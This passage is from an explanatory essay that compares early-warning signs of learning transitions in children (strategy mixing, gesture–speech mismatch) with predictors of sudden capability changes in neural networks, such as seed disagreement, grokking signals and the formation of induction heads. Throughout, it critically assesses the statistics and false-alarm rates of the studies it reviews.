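They suggest that gesture–speech mismatches are another sign of lost stability. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because it concerns fluctuations around a single level of performance, and a mismatch is a difference between two ways of expressing an idea.

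### A change that is half complete

Van der Maas and Molenaar also point out that when answers are either right or wrong, the variance depends on the score. This gives a much simpler explanation for a rise in variability. If a learner uses a new strategy (recorded as 1) with probability p and an old one (recorded as 0) otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). It is 0 when p = 0, 0.09 when p = 0.1, 0.25 when p = 0.5, and 0.09 again when p = 0.9.

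Any gradual switch from one strategy to another must therefore pass through a period of high variability, even if both strategies are stable. Variability peaks halfway through the switch, when the learner already uses the new strategy half the time (p = 0.5), so the peak can't predict that a switch will begin. It also doesn't guarantee that the switch will continue, since a learner could stay at p = 0.5 for months. A gradual switch could produce the cycle of few strategies, then many, then few.

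In Siegler's account, p(1 − p) affects how fast a child changes. The gains in the practice example were proportional to it, apart from an adjustment for the child's overall success rate, so a child who mixed the strategies more evenly would change faster. But she would still need to have begun using the better strategy.

To tell lost stability from simple mixing, researchers need more than a count of strategies:

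| Measurement | Old strategy is losing stability | Learner is mixing two stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| When variability rises | Before the new strategy appears | Once the learner starts using the new strategy |
| Variation within the old strategy | Grows | Stays the same |
| Correlation between successive readings | Rises towards 1 | Near zero if each choice is independent |
| Recovery after a disturbance | Slows down | Stays the same |

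The correlation can be misleading if p changes during the recording. A child who uses the old strategy on ten problems and then the new one on ten more will give highly correlated answers, though nothing has slowed down. Researchers have to remove such trends first, or look only at the period before the new strategy appears.

Detecting variation within a strategy requires a continuous measure. Van der Maas and Molenaar's test included a suitable task, in which children tried to fill a glass on the screen with as much liquid as another glass of a different shape. A child who judges only by height should fill it to about the same height each time. If she is losing stability, her levels should spread out and drift before she gives a conserving answer. Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed this analysis but did not report it. Eleven sessions would also be too few to measure the correlation well,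 because if its true value were 0.37, an estimate from 11 readings would typically be off by about 0.3.

Testing for hysteresis is another way to distinguish between the explanations. Van der Maas and Molenaar rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 cm long, shortened it again in the same steps, and asked at each length whether it weighed the same as an unrolled ball. A child between two stable judgements should show hysteresis, changing her answer at one length as the sausage gets longer and at another as it gets shorter. Of the 65 children, 43 answered correctly throughout. Among the other 22, the researchers counted 11 cases of hysteresis or a single jump, but they considered the results inconclusive. With only seven judgements per sequence, a child who was switching unpredictably could produce some of these patterns by chance.

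### Gears and blackboards

Stephen, Dixon and Isenhower (2009) looked for signs of instability in adults' movements just before a discovery. They showed people a row of interlocking gears and asked which way the last one would turn. As *De-sync* describes, people first solve such problems by following the motion of each gear with their hands. Later they tend to notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, which lets them solve the problems much faster.

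*Increase in Mutual Information During Interaction with the Environment Contributes to Perception* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded people's finger movements and used how they repeated over time to calculate entropy, a measure of disorder that is higher when movements are less predictable. Entropy rose to a peak and then fell before people discovered the alternating pattern. In a second experiment, the researchers made the environment more disordered, and people discovered the pattern sooner.

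In *The Self-Organization of Insight*, Stephen and Dixon (2008) had argued that an insight is a new structure that forms in an unstable system, and that theories that treat thinking as symbol manipulation can't explain it. The gear experiments are better evidence of an early sign of change than most of the work with children, because the researchers followed each person up to the discovery, but they don't establish what causes the sign. Entropy, like variance, is highest in an even mixture, so the peak could come from people who had begun to notice the pattern and were following some gears fully and others only partly. The second experiment shows that disorder can help people discover the pattern, but the disorder may have helped by making the gears harder to follow, which gave people a reason to look for another method.

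In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar sign in experts. They filmed mathematicians trying to prove theorems at a blackboard and tracked how they moved between the things they had written. These shifts became less predictable in the minutes before a mathematician voiced a sudden insight.

This too is variation within one person before an event. However, a mathematician who is about to connect two parts of a proof may already be looking back and forth between parts that had seemed unrelated. The unpredictable behaviour could be an early part of the insight, much as the children in Siegler and Stern's study used a shortcut before they reported it. To use the behaviour to predict an insight, one would also need to know how often it occurs without an insight following.

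### Hands and voice out of step

De Jonge-Hoekstra, Van der Steen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymmetric Dynamic Attunement of Speech and Gestures*, explain mismatches through the control of movement. Even a simple utterance involves more than 70 muscles, and a gesture involves dozens in the arm and hand. Speaking and gesturing also share some of the brain's resources. They usually stay coordinated on a familiar task, but compete for these resources on a new or difficult one. The researchers propose that this competition can disrupt their coordination and produce a mismatch.

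Researchers studied 12 Dutch children, five in kindergarten and seven in first grade, who were working out how an air-powered cannon fired ping-pong balls. Coders rated the complexity of the understanding shown in each utterance and gesture. The researchers then compared the speech and gesture ratings at every possible delay to see whether a type of understanding tended to appear first in gesture or in speech.

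In kindergarten, gestures were ahead of speech by an average of 18 seconds, while in first grade speech was ahead by less than a second. The kindergarten average comes from only four children, whose gestures led by 2 to 36 seconds. A fifth child was left out because they showed no clear pattern. For the child with the 36-second lead, speech appeared to be ahead on another of the study's measures.

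The study also did not measure mismatches directly. A child could talk about the pump while gesturing about the balloon, and the speech and gesture would count as similar if the ideas were equally complex. De Jonge-Hoekstra and colleagues leave to future research whether competition between the two systems causes mismatches.

Poor coordination could easily explain why a gesture comes early or late. It less easily explains why the gesture conveys a complete strategy, sometimes a correct one, that the child rates higher than strategies she has never expressed. The deaf children described earlier produced mismatches between signs and gestures, both made with the hands, so a mismatch doesn't require separate systems for hand and voice. Two activities of the same hands could still compete, however.

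The coordination account and the two-ideas account could both explain why discordant children remembered fewer words, but only the coordination account treats the extra effort as a cause of mismatches. If effort disrupts coordination, adding another demand should produce more mismatches, even on a concept that the child has mastered. If the effort instead comes from having two ideas, another demand shouldn't have this effect, because it shouldn't give the child a second strategy. Researchers could test this by asking children who already understand conservation to explain it while remembering a list of words.

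## Networks trained from different seeds: does disagreement rise before a change?

Most signs of readiness in children are inconsistencies within one child. Much of the comparable work on neural networks instead measures disagreement between networks trained from different seeds, which are more like different children. To study inconsistency within a single network, researchers have to use one training run and reword the prompt, sample several answers to the same prompt, or compare neighbouring checkpoints.

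| In children | In networks |
|---|---|
| One child always answers 17 and another always answers 12 | Two seeds give different answers, each of them consistently |
| One child switches strategy between similar problems | One checkpoint gives different answers to reworded prompts or repeated samples |
| One child's strategies change from session to session | Neighbouring checkpoints of one run give different answers |

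Some arithmetic separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose each network answers a type of problem correctly with its own probability q, and m is the average of q over all the networks. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of all the answers pooled together is m(1 − m), which splits exactly:

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

If q is a network's probability of answering correctly, the average of q(1 − q) measures inconsistency within networks, and the variance of q measures differences between them. If every network is right half the time, the pooled variance of 0.25 comes entirely from inconsistency within networks. If half the networks are always right and the others always wrong, it comes entirely from differences between them. Someone who saw only the pooled answers could not tell these cases apart.

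Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, argue that researchers should study networks in groups, much as they study participants in an experiment. They trained ten networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, changing only the random starting values. The networks reached similar accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9%. They then measured how differently each network responded internally to the two images in every pair from a set of 1,000 test images. In the final layer, two networks' measurements shared, on average, only 44% of their variance. The networks were most alike after their first pass through the training images and grew less alike as their accuracy rose, so growing disagreement between seeds may simply accompany learning.

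Training data that favours conflicting rules can cause both disagreement between seeds and instability within a run. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks from 50 seeds to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or, correctly, the main one. The training questions fitted both rules, but a sentence like "The child who can swim will win" separates them, because only the correct rule moves "will". On such sentences, the runs whose accuracy stayed steady ended at either 100% or 0%, so each followed one rule consistently. In the remaining runs, accuracy swung back and forth between checkpoints. When the researchers mixed training sentences that favoured different rules, more runs swung, and the steady runs split between the two rules.

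Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a similar link across benchmarks. They trained ten language models that differed only in their starting values, and ten that differed only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks with more variable scores across these models also tended to have more variable scores between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order).

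Both studies identify tasks or training data that make results unstable, but neither shows that seeds start to disagree at the moment individual runs become inconsistent. Qin and colleagues' measure of swings averages over a whole run, so it can't show whether the swings grew before a network settled on a rule.

### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed agreement between seeds through training. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers compared the probabilities p and p′ that two networks gave in the same context, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

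KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w. The researchers averaged the result over pairs of seeds and over contexts, then reversed the sign, so zero means identical predictions and more negative values mean greater disagreement.

Suppose one network gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.5 each, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first network from the second is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The measure is not symmetric, and the divergence of the second from the first is 0.37. The formula ignores which word really came next, so two networks that make identical wrong predictions have a divergence of zero.

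*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of language models. Fehlauer and colleagues tested models from this collection on 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They found four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | The networks' predictions |
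|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Barely changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Reflect how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to about 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to depend on the context, in different ways in different seeds |
| From about 2,000 | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, rises at the start of the last phase. The researchers measured it by how much better a network predicted the 500th token of a passage from the previous 400 tokens than from the previous 50. Induction heads form at around the same time. These are attention components, parts of the network that draw on earlier tokens, and they continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

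The networks' predictions improved throughout training, even while networks trained from different seeds were coming to disagree more. Agreement on common words held up fairly well after step 256, but on rare words the networks disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. The smallest models never really reconverged and finished with about as much overall disagreement as they started with.

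The phases were broadly the same when the networks were tested on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. In a second family of models, MultiBERT, the seeds also diverged and then slowly reconverged. MultiBERT's saved checkpoints skip from the start of training to step 20,000, so they can't show the earlier phases.

### A class is not a child

From step 256 onwards, this record resembles the cycle that Alibali and others proposed for children, from few strategies to many and back to few, but their cycle takes place within a single child. Variety across a class could rise and fall even if no child ever had more than one strategy at a time. For example, every child might answer 17 at first, some might later answer 12 or 7, and all might finally answer 7. Likewise, the divergence of the seeds doesn't show that any single network became inconsistent.

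Van der Wal and colleagues came closer to measuring both kinds of variation in the same collection of models. They gave the networks multiple-choice questions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They also compared each network's answers during training with its own answers at the end. This self-consistency reached about 0.5 near step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then rose.

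Around step 1,000, then, the networks agreed more with one another than with their own later versions. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the seeds may at first settle on the same wrong answer, like a class in which everyone answers 17. If so, high agreement early in training reflects a shared mistake, and the networks must lose some of that agreement to improve.

When the networks start to diverge also depends on the measure. Their agreement on multiple-choice answers peaked near step 1,000, but their next-token probabilities had already been drifting apart for several hundred steps. Anyone using divergence as a warning would have to choose the measure beforehand, because it would be easy to find one afterwards with a convenient lead time.

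### Why the divergence is not yet a warning

The seeds begin to diverge at about step 256, more than 1,700 steps before in-context learning rises at about step 2,000. This divergence may be the beginning of the change rather than a warning of it, because it starts when the networks first use context at all, and in-context learning is a more developed use of context. The unconscious shortcuts in Siegler and Stern's study had the same weakness.

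Each run also contains only one such event. All 25 networks trained on the same kind of text with similar schedules and went through the phases at about the same steps, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Almost anything that changed between steps 256 and 2,000 would seem to predict the rise in in-context learning. Fehlauer and colleagues examined checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 but none in between, so the true turning point could be some way from step 2,000.

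There were also no comparison runs in which in-context learning never appeared, so we don't know the rate of false alarms, in which seeds diverge but the predicted change doesn't follow.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, also changed during this period. Training began with a warm-up, in which the rate climbed from near zero. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the warm-up ended around step 2,000, just when the seeds stopped diverging. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected the phases, but add that the schedule can't be the only influence, because the three smallest model sizes had the same learning rates and differed in how well their seeds converged. This is a fair point about the differences between sizes, but it doesn't show that the seeds would have diverged at the same time under another schedule.

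Experiments on training stability give another reason to take the schedule seriously. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight (one of the network's adjustable numbers) was enough to send the copies to different solutions, meaning that blending their weights produced a worse network. The same change had no such effect later in training. A longer warm-up made the copies more likely to reach the same solution, but it didn't remove the early instability.

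Some divergence between seeds may reflect how sensitive early training is to chance, regardless of what the network is about to learn. Researchers could test this by retraining the same models with shorter and longer learning-rate warm-ups and checking whether the timing of the divergence follows the warm-up schedule or the point when the models first use context. A slow warm-up could also delay learning, so both might shift together. If they shifted by different amounts, the result would help distinguish the two explanations.

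### Outcomes that split into two groups

Networks trained from different seeds can also differ in whether a change happens at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At the smallest sizes, every network failed. At larger sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks mostly right and others mostly wrong. The share of successful networks then rose fairly gradually with size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

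This helps to explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers usually train one network at each size. If one network happens to fail and the next larger one succeeds, the ability seems to have appeared between those sizes, although the chance of success may have risen only a little.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong can create an artificial split, so the researchers also used a continuous score based on the probability the network assigned to the least likely token of the right answer. The two groups still appeared with this score.

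They found a similar split with an existing language model of half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each resulting version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero on them. At 10%, one group scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every version scored around 25% or better. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the split was largely between versions that had learned to produce a valid answer and versions that hadn't. The split also appeared in a continuous score (p < .001), but values of the general training loss, which measures error in predicting text, formed a single smooth group.

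This kind of disagreement can be a useful early sign that larger networks may succeed more often, because a few successes at a size where most seeds fail show that the task can be learned. But on a counting task in the same study, the share of successful seeds fell over part of the range of widths as the networks got wider, then rose again.

Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, so the sign also applies to the step from one network size to the next. It doesn't show when a particular run will change. Some of the failed addition networks might have succeeded with more training, since they trained for 30,000 steps and a seed that needed 40,000 would have counted as a failure.

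### How much the timing varies

In grokking, a network's accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, long after it has fitted its training examples. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, studied this with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. Kataria used 113 or 97 in place of 12. The networks trained on some pairs of numbers, and Kataria dated grokking to the first training step at which a network got more than 95% of the remaining pairs right.

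Most of the study compared different settings, with one seed each. To see how much the seed matters, Kataria retrained ten settings with five seeds each and divided the standard deviation of the grokking time by its mean. The median across the ten settings was 8%. For a network that takes 10,000 steps on average, that is a standard deviation of 800 steps, so most seeds would grok within a couple of thousand steps of one another.

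Kataria reports a maximum of 18%, for a setting near the boundary where grokking fails. This boundary depends mainly on weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Nearly all settings led to grokking with strong weight decay, but fewer than 60% did so within 150,000 steps with the weakest.

The evidence that chance matters more near the boundary is weak, although the idea is plausible. When a lesson barely works, small differences between children are also more likely to decide who learns. An estimate of spread from five runs is typically off by about a third, so the largest of ten estimates would exceed the median even if the true spread were the same everywhere. Kataria's table of the ten settings also omits the one with 18% and lists another with 68%. In the 68% setting, four of the five runs grokked, after only 350 steps on average, so a difference of a few hundred steps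 was a large percentage of the average.

The timing of other transitions varies more or less than this across seeds. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated training in six settings with three seeds each and found that induction heads emerged at similar times across seeds. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, gave networks a string of characters with several possible answers, along with a short code that identified the right one. The networks first ignored the code and guessed evenly among the possible answers, then suddenly began to use it. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the time before this switch was between 22% and 71% of the mean, depending on the setting.

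When networks trained from different seeds change at nearly the same point in training, there can be only a short period in which some succeed and others fail. Someone who has already trained one network can then predict roughly when the next will change, and gains little from watching for disagreement.

### A limit on right-or-wrong measures

Even when networks jump at widely different times, disagreement about success has a basic weakness as a warning. Suppose each network scores 0 until its own jump and 1 afterwards, and let F(t) be the share of networks that have jumped by step t. The average score is then F(t), and the variance between networks is F(t)(1 − F(t)), which is zero until the first network jumps.

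This variance has the same form as that of one child who mixes an old and a new strategy, but F measures how many networks have already changed. Before the first jump, F and the variance are both zero, so the variance gives no warning of that jump.

In 30 runs that Howe (2026) trained for *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. If the jumps had been evenly spaced, about 60 steps apart, the variance would have developed like this:

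| Step | Runs that have jumped | F | Variance F(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,650 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 6,500 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7,000 | 23 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 7,400 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The spacing of the jumps affects only the middle rows. Wherever the jumps fall within the range, the variance is zero for the first 5,649 steps and peaks when half the networks have already changed.

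The first jump could still warn of jumps in the other 29 runs. If the jumps were evenly spaced, the warning would come about 900 steps before the others, on average. But it would come at the same step for every run, so it wouldn't show which would jump next. A researcher could predict the jumps just as well by noting when earlier runs had jumped.

Variance can also stay high when no more networks are about to change. If only 20 of 30 seeds ever succeed, F levels off at two thirds and the variance stays at 0.22 for the rest of training. Anyone who read high variance as a sign of coming change would then be wrong about each of the ten failing seeds. Someone monitoring the runs would see this pattern in the split outcomes that Zhao and colleagues found.

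### Measures that change before the jump

The limit applies because the score stays at zero until a network succeeds, whereas a graded measure can change earlier. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1% to 1% in some networks and to 10% in others, while a wrong answer remains more likely in all of them. If the networks always give their most likely answer, they all still score zero, so their accuracy shows no disagreement. But the natural logarithms of the probabilities, −4.6 and −2.3, already differ clearly. The divergence measure that Fehlauer and colleagues used could also detect such a difference, as could measurements inside the network.

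In Sahasrabudhe's task, one such measure is how much the error grows when a researcher shuffles the codes between problems. Shuffling makes no difference while a network ignores the codes. With 20 possible answers, the effect of shuffling became detectable at about step 2,750, and the error dropped at about step 8,700. Some of this lead may come from a lower threshold, because the effect of shuffling had to reach only 0.1 on the error scale, while the error itself had to fall by about 1.5.

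A graded measure can still be useless as a warning. In the 30 runs above, Howe found that the gradual improvement in copying before the jump did not predict when a run would jump (ρ = −0.03), though a measurement inside the network did. The internal differences that Mehrer and colleagues measured were also graded and grew through most of training as the networks improved. To use a measure as a warning, a researcher therefore has to show that it changes more before a jump than it does in networks that never jump.

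Grokking would be a good test, because Kataria's boundary separates settings where most networks grok from settings where many don't. Researchers could train networks from several seeds on each side of the boundary, compare their predictions on new problems, and set an alarm threshold in advance. They should look for falling as well as rising disagreement. Before grokking, a network fits its training problems but gets many new ones wrong, and nothing in the training data makes networks from different seeds produce the same wrong answers. The networks would probably disagree until grokking begins, and the first sign of it might be growing agreement between their predictions.

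## Successive checkpoints: can a single training run announce a coming change?

Comparing seeds requires training many networks. A researcher who trains only one has to rely on its successive checkpoints, much as Siegler relied on repeated sessions with the same child. Grokking is a good test of this approach because accuracy can stay flat for thousands of steps before it improves, with no sign of the coming change.

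### Oscillations in the early loss

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, wanted to predict early in training whether a network would grok, meaning that it would get new examples right long after fitting its training examples. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on modular addition. One network fitted its training examples within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to get new ones right. The researchers noticed that the training loss (the error on the training examples) went up and down in runs that grokked. To measure this, they filtered the slow trend out of the loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the variance of what was left. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the pattern of variance looked similar to the pattern of accuracy on new examples at step 10,000.

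This is variability within a single learner, and it resembles the growing fluctuations of a system losing stability. But the comparison was visual, and it concerned whether a network would grok, not when. Notsawo and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate, although they noted that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

Each point on the grid was also a different training setting, and the setting affects both the oscillations and the chance of grokking. Someone who knew the learning rate and weight decay might have predicted the outcome equally well without looking at the loss. A rule learned from one grid may also not work on another. These networks generalized best with weak weight decay, whereas Kataria's grokked most reliably with strong weight decay. A better test would keep the setting fixed, vary only the seed, and check whether networks with larger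 early oscillations were more likely to grok.

### When the order of the examples matters

Another signal measures how sensitive training is to the order of the examples. A researcher takes a partly trained network and two small batches of training examples, A and B, and updates the network on A and then B. She then goes back to the same starting point and updates it on B and then A. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how far apart the two results are:

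defect = distance between the two results / (length of step on A × length of step on B)

Both step lengths in the formula are measured from the starting point. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0. Batch A pulls it towards 1, batch B pulls it towards 3, and each update moves it a tenth of the way. Updating on A and then B takes the weight to 0.1 and then 0.39. The reverse order takes it to 0.3 and then 0.37. The results differ by 0.02, so the defect is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.3), or 0.67.

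Xu trained 13 networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level. Twelve networks grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the other. Xu also trained networks to track how deeply brackets are nested. In the run-by-run results for that task, the alarm went off 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking in all 15 networks that grokked.

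These lead times are impressive, but the alarm says little about when a network will grok. This is clearest among runs with the same learning rate:

| Task and learning rate | Steps at which the alarm came | Steps at which the same runs grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000; 9,000; 13,500 | 44,000; 32,000; 29,000 |
| Commands, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 4,000; 16,000 |

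In the top row, three identical alarms preceded grokking times that differed by more than a factor of two. In the middle row, the earliest alarm came in the run that grokked last.

Xu also reports that lead time on the commands task grows as the 1.18th power of grokking time (R² = 0.99), and concludes that the signal is most useful in slow runs. An alarm that always came at the same step would produce much the same power law, because lead time is grokking time minus alarm time. If the alarm always came at step 1,000, networks that grokked at steps 2,000 and 100,000 would have leads of 1,000 and 99,000 steps, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17.

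The false-alarm rate is unknown. In earlier work on modular arithmetic (*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, 2026), Xu found that the signal rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. But it also rose 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the networks never grokked, well past the tenfold rise that forms part of the alarm rule. Xu's later paper reports no false positives among six control runs, but this means only that the controls didn't grok, and the paper doesn't report how many of them set off the alarm.

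The defect can also rise because the training steps get shorter. If the batches in the one-weight example pulled towards 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3, every step would be half as long and the defect would double to 1.33, although the curvature of the loss would be the same. Steps often shrink once a network has fitted its training examples, so a rise in the defect may partly show that memorization is over. In a real network the curvature may shrink too, which would offset the effect.

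Xu tried to change the signal as well as observe it. Adding noise that raised the defect made grokking happen earlier on the commands and brackets tasks but had no effect in modular arithmetic. Restricting the networks to the directions in which their weights had already been moving delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But this restriction, like telling children not to gesture, could have hindered learning for reasons unrelated to the signal.

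A long lead time can be worthless if the sign also appears in runs that never grok, as happened with an even earlier sign. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, measured when a network's internal activity had spread out enough for a simple clustering model to split it into groups. In 15 runs on modular addition, this happened between steps 34 and 60. With the standard settings, grokking came more than 8,800 steps later, at about step 8,900. But three runs without weight decay passed the threshold just as early and never grokked in 50,000 steps. Runs with weaker weight decay also passed it as early, but grokked at about step 38,000. Yang suggests combining the sign with the strength of weight decay to forecast grokking, but in these runs almost all the predictive information would come from the weight decay.

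### How concentrated the network's activity is

Other researchers look for signs of progress instead of instability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a progress measure as a quantity inside a network that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Such a measure can track the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes, and it doesn't have to involve any inconsistency.

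Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, used a measure of this kind. They fed a network 512 training examples and recorded the activity of 128 units just before its output. They then calculated what share of the variation between examples lay along each of 128 directions, and summarized the shares as an entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

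Here pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k, and d is the number of directions. H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. With four directions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.68.

This entropy measures how spread out the network's responses to different examples are at one moment, not how inconsistent its behaviour is. A network with high entropy can still give the same answer to a problem every time. A fall in entropy, rather than a rise, signals a coming change, as the network's activity concentrates on the structure it needs for the task.

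In ten runs on modular addition, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. A drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps preceded grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. On a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, such a drop preceded grokking in only 5 of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to how quickly those networks grokked.

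They also used the level of H to forecast how long was left:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 4,700 steps until grokking at H = 0.70 and about 1,300 at H = 0.65. It explained 54% of the variance in remaining time. The 95% interval for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, so at H = 0.70 grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away.

The number of steps already trained is an obvious alternative predictor of the remaining time, which falls by one with every step. Truong and colleagues compared seven predictors but didn't include this one. They list the grokking times of five further runs, ranging from 9,200 to 26,500 steps. For those five, a straight-line forecast from the step count alone would explain only about 12% of the variance in remaining time, so the entropy probably contains information beyond the step count.

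They report an average lead of 12,370 steps for the forecast, but this figure is harder to interpret. They counted the lead from the moment the forecast first came within 20% of the true grokking time, and nobody can recognize that moment until the network has grokked. The average error of about 4% applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when a warning is of little use.

Forecasts based on how fast the entropy was changing did worse than always guessing the average remaining time, perhaps because differences between neighbouring measurements are noisy.

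Truong and colleagues also found a false alarm. In a simpler network without attention, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the usual level at grokking, but accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They conclude that concentrated activity isn't enough for generalization. Some of their evidence that it matters comes from mixing part of one example's activity into another's, which kept the entropy up and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps (p = .044). But the mixing might also have slowed learning by blurring information the network needed.

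### A component that forms first

Howe's 30 small transformers, which used induction heads to copy repeated sequences, allow a stricter test because only their seeds differed.

Suppose the text contains A B C and later A B, so that the next token should be C. An induction head has to find the earlier C, but the token C alone doesn't show what came before it. The previous-token head, an attention component in an earlier layer, adds information about each token to the position after it. The position of the earlier C then includes the information that it comes after B, and the induction head can use this to find C and copy it.

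Howe measured how strongly each network's first layer attended to the previous token and set an alarm for when this score reached 0.10. The alarm was meant to predict when the network's copying advantage would reach 2 nats in two tests in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means roughly that repetition made the right token seven times as probable.

| Possible sign | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead |
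|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head reaches its threshold | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss reaches a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, gradual rise in copying | −0.03 | None established |

The loss, with a threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs as accurately as the head did. But it reached that threshold only once the jump was under way, and in at least one run slightly after the jump. A sign can therefore have an almost perfect correlation and still give no useful warning. Howe had planned to compare the signs by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

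The head gave a modest practical gain. All 30 jumps fell within a 1,750-step range, so someone who knew that range could have guessed its midpoint for every run and been off by at most 875 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set forecast intervals 300 steps wide, and these contained the jump in all of the other 15 runs.

Howe then applied the rule, without changing it, to new networks. It was right for all 10 wider networks trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. However, the lead time more than doubled when Howe halved either the learning rate or the number of examples per update.

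The ratio of the jump step to the alarm step stayed fairly stable, with a median of about 1.19 across 80 runs. Howe's new rule, based on this ratio, predicts a jump at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in all five runs at an untried learning rate. The new rule applies to more settings but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts a jump between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range is nearly as wide as the whole range of jumps in the original 30 runs, so a precise forecast still requires earlier runs with similar settings.

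### Runs in which the change cannot happen

To measure false alarms, a researcher needs runs in which the predicted change never comes. A network that hasn't changed by the end of training might have done so later, so Howe built networks that could not learn to copy. Ten trained on text without repetition, where copying doesn't help, and five had only one layer, which is too few for this mechanism.

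None of these 15 networks set off the alarm. The previous-token head didn't form in the ten with no repetition, although Howe had expected it to. In that artificial language, the next token depended only on the current one, so information about the previous token was useful only for copying.

Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one. This gave the head another use, and it formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, so it was a false alarm in each of them.

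Before these runs, Howe had also specified a combined sign, which required the head to reach its threshold and copying to show some early improvement in the same test. This sign gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn to copy, it appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the jump, and the order in which the networks showed it exactly matched the order in which they jumped.

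The combined sign is clearly better than the head alone, but the test was fairly easy because the sign requires some improvement in copying, and the blocked networks had nothing to learn copying from. Networks that began to copy and then stalled would be a harder test. With only ten blocked runs, finding no false alarms is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 30%.

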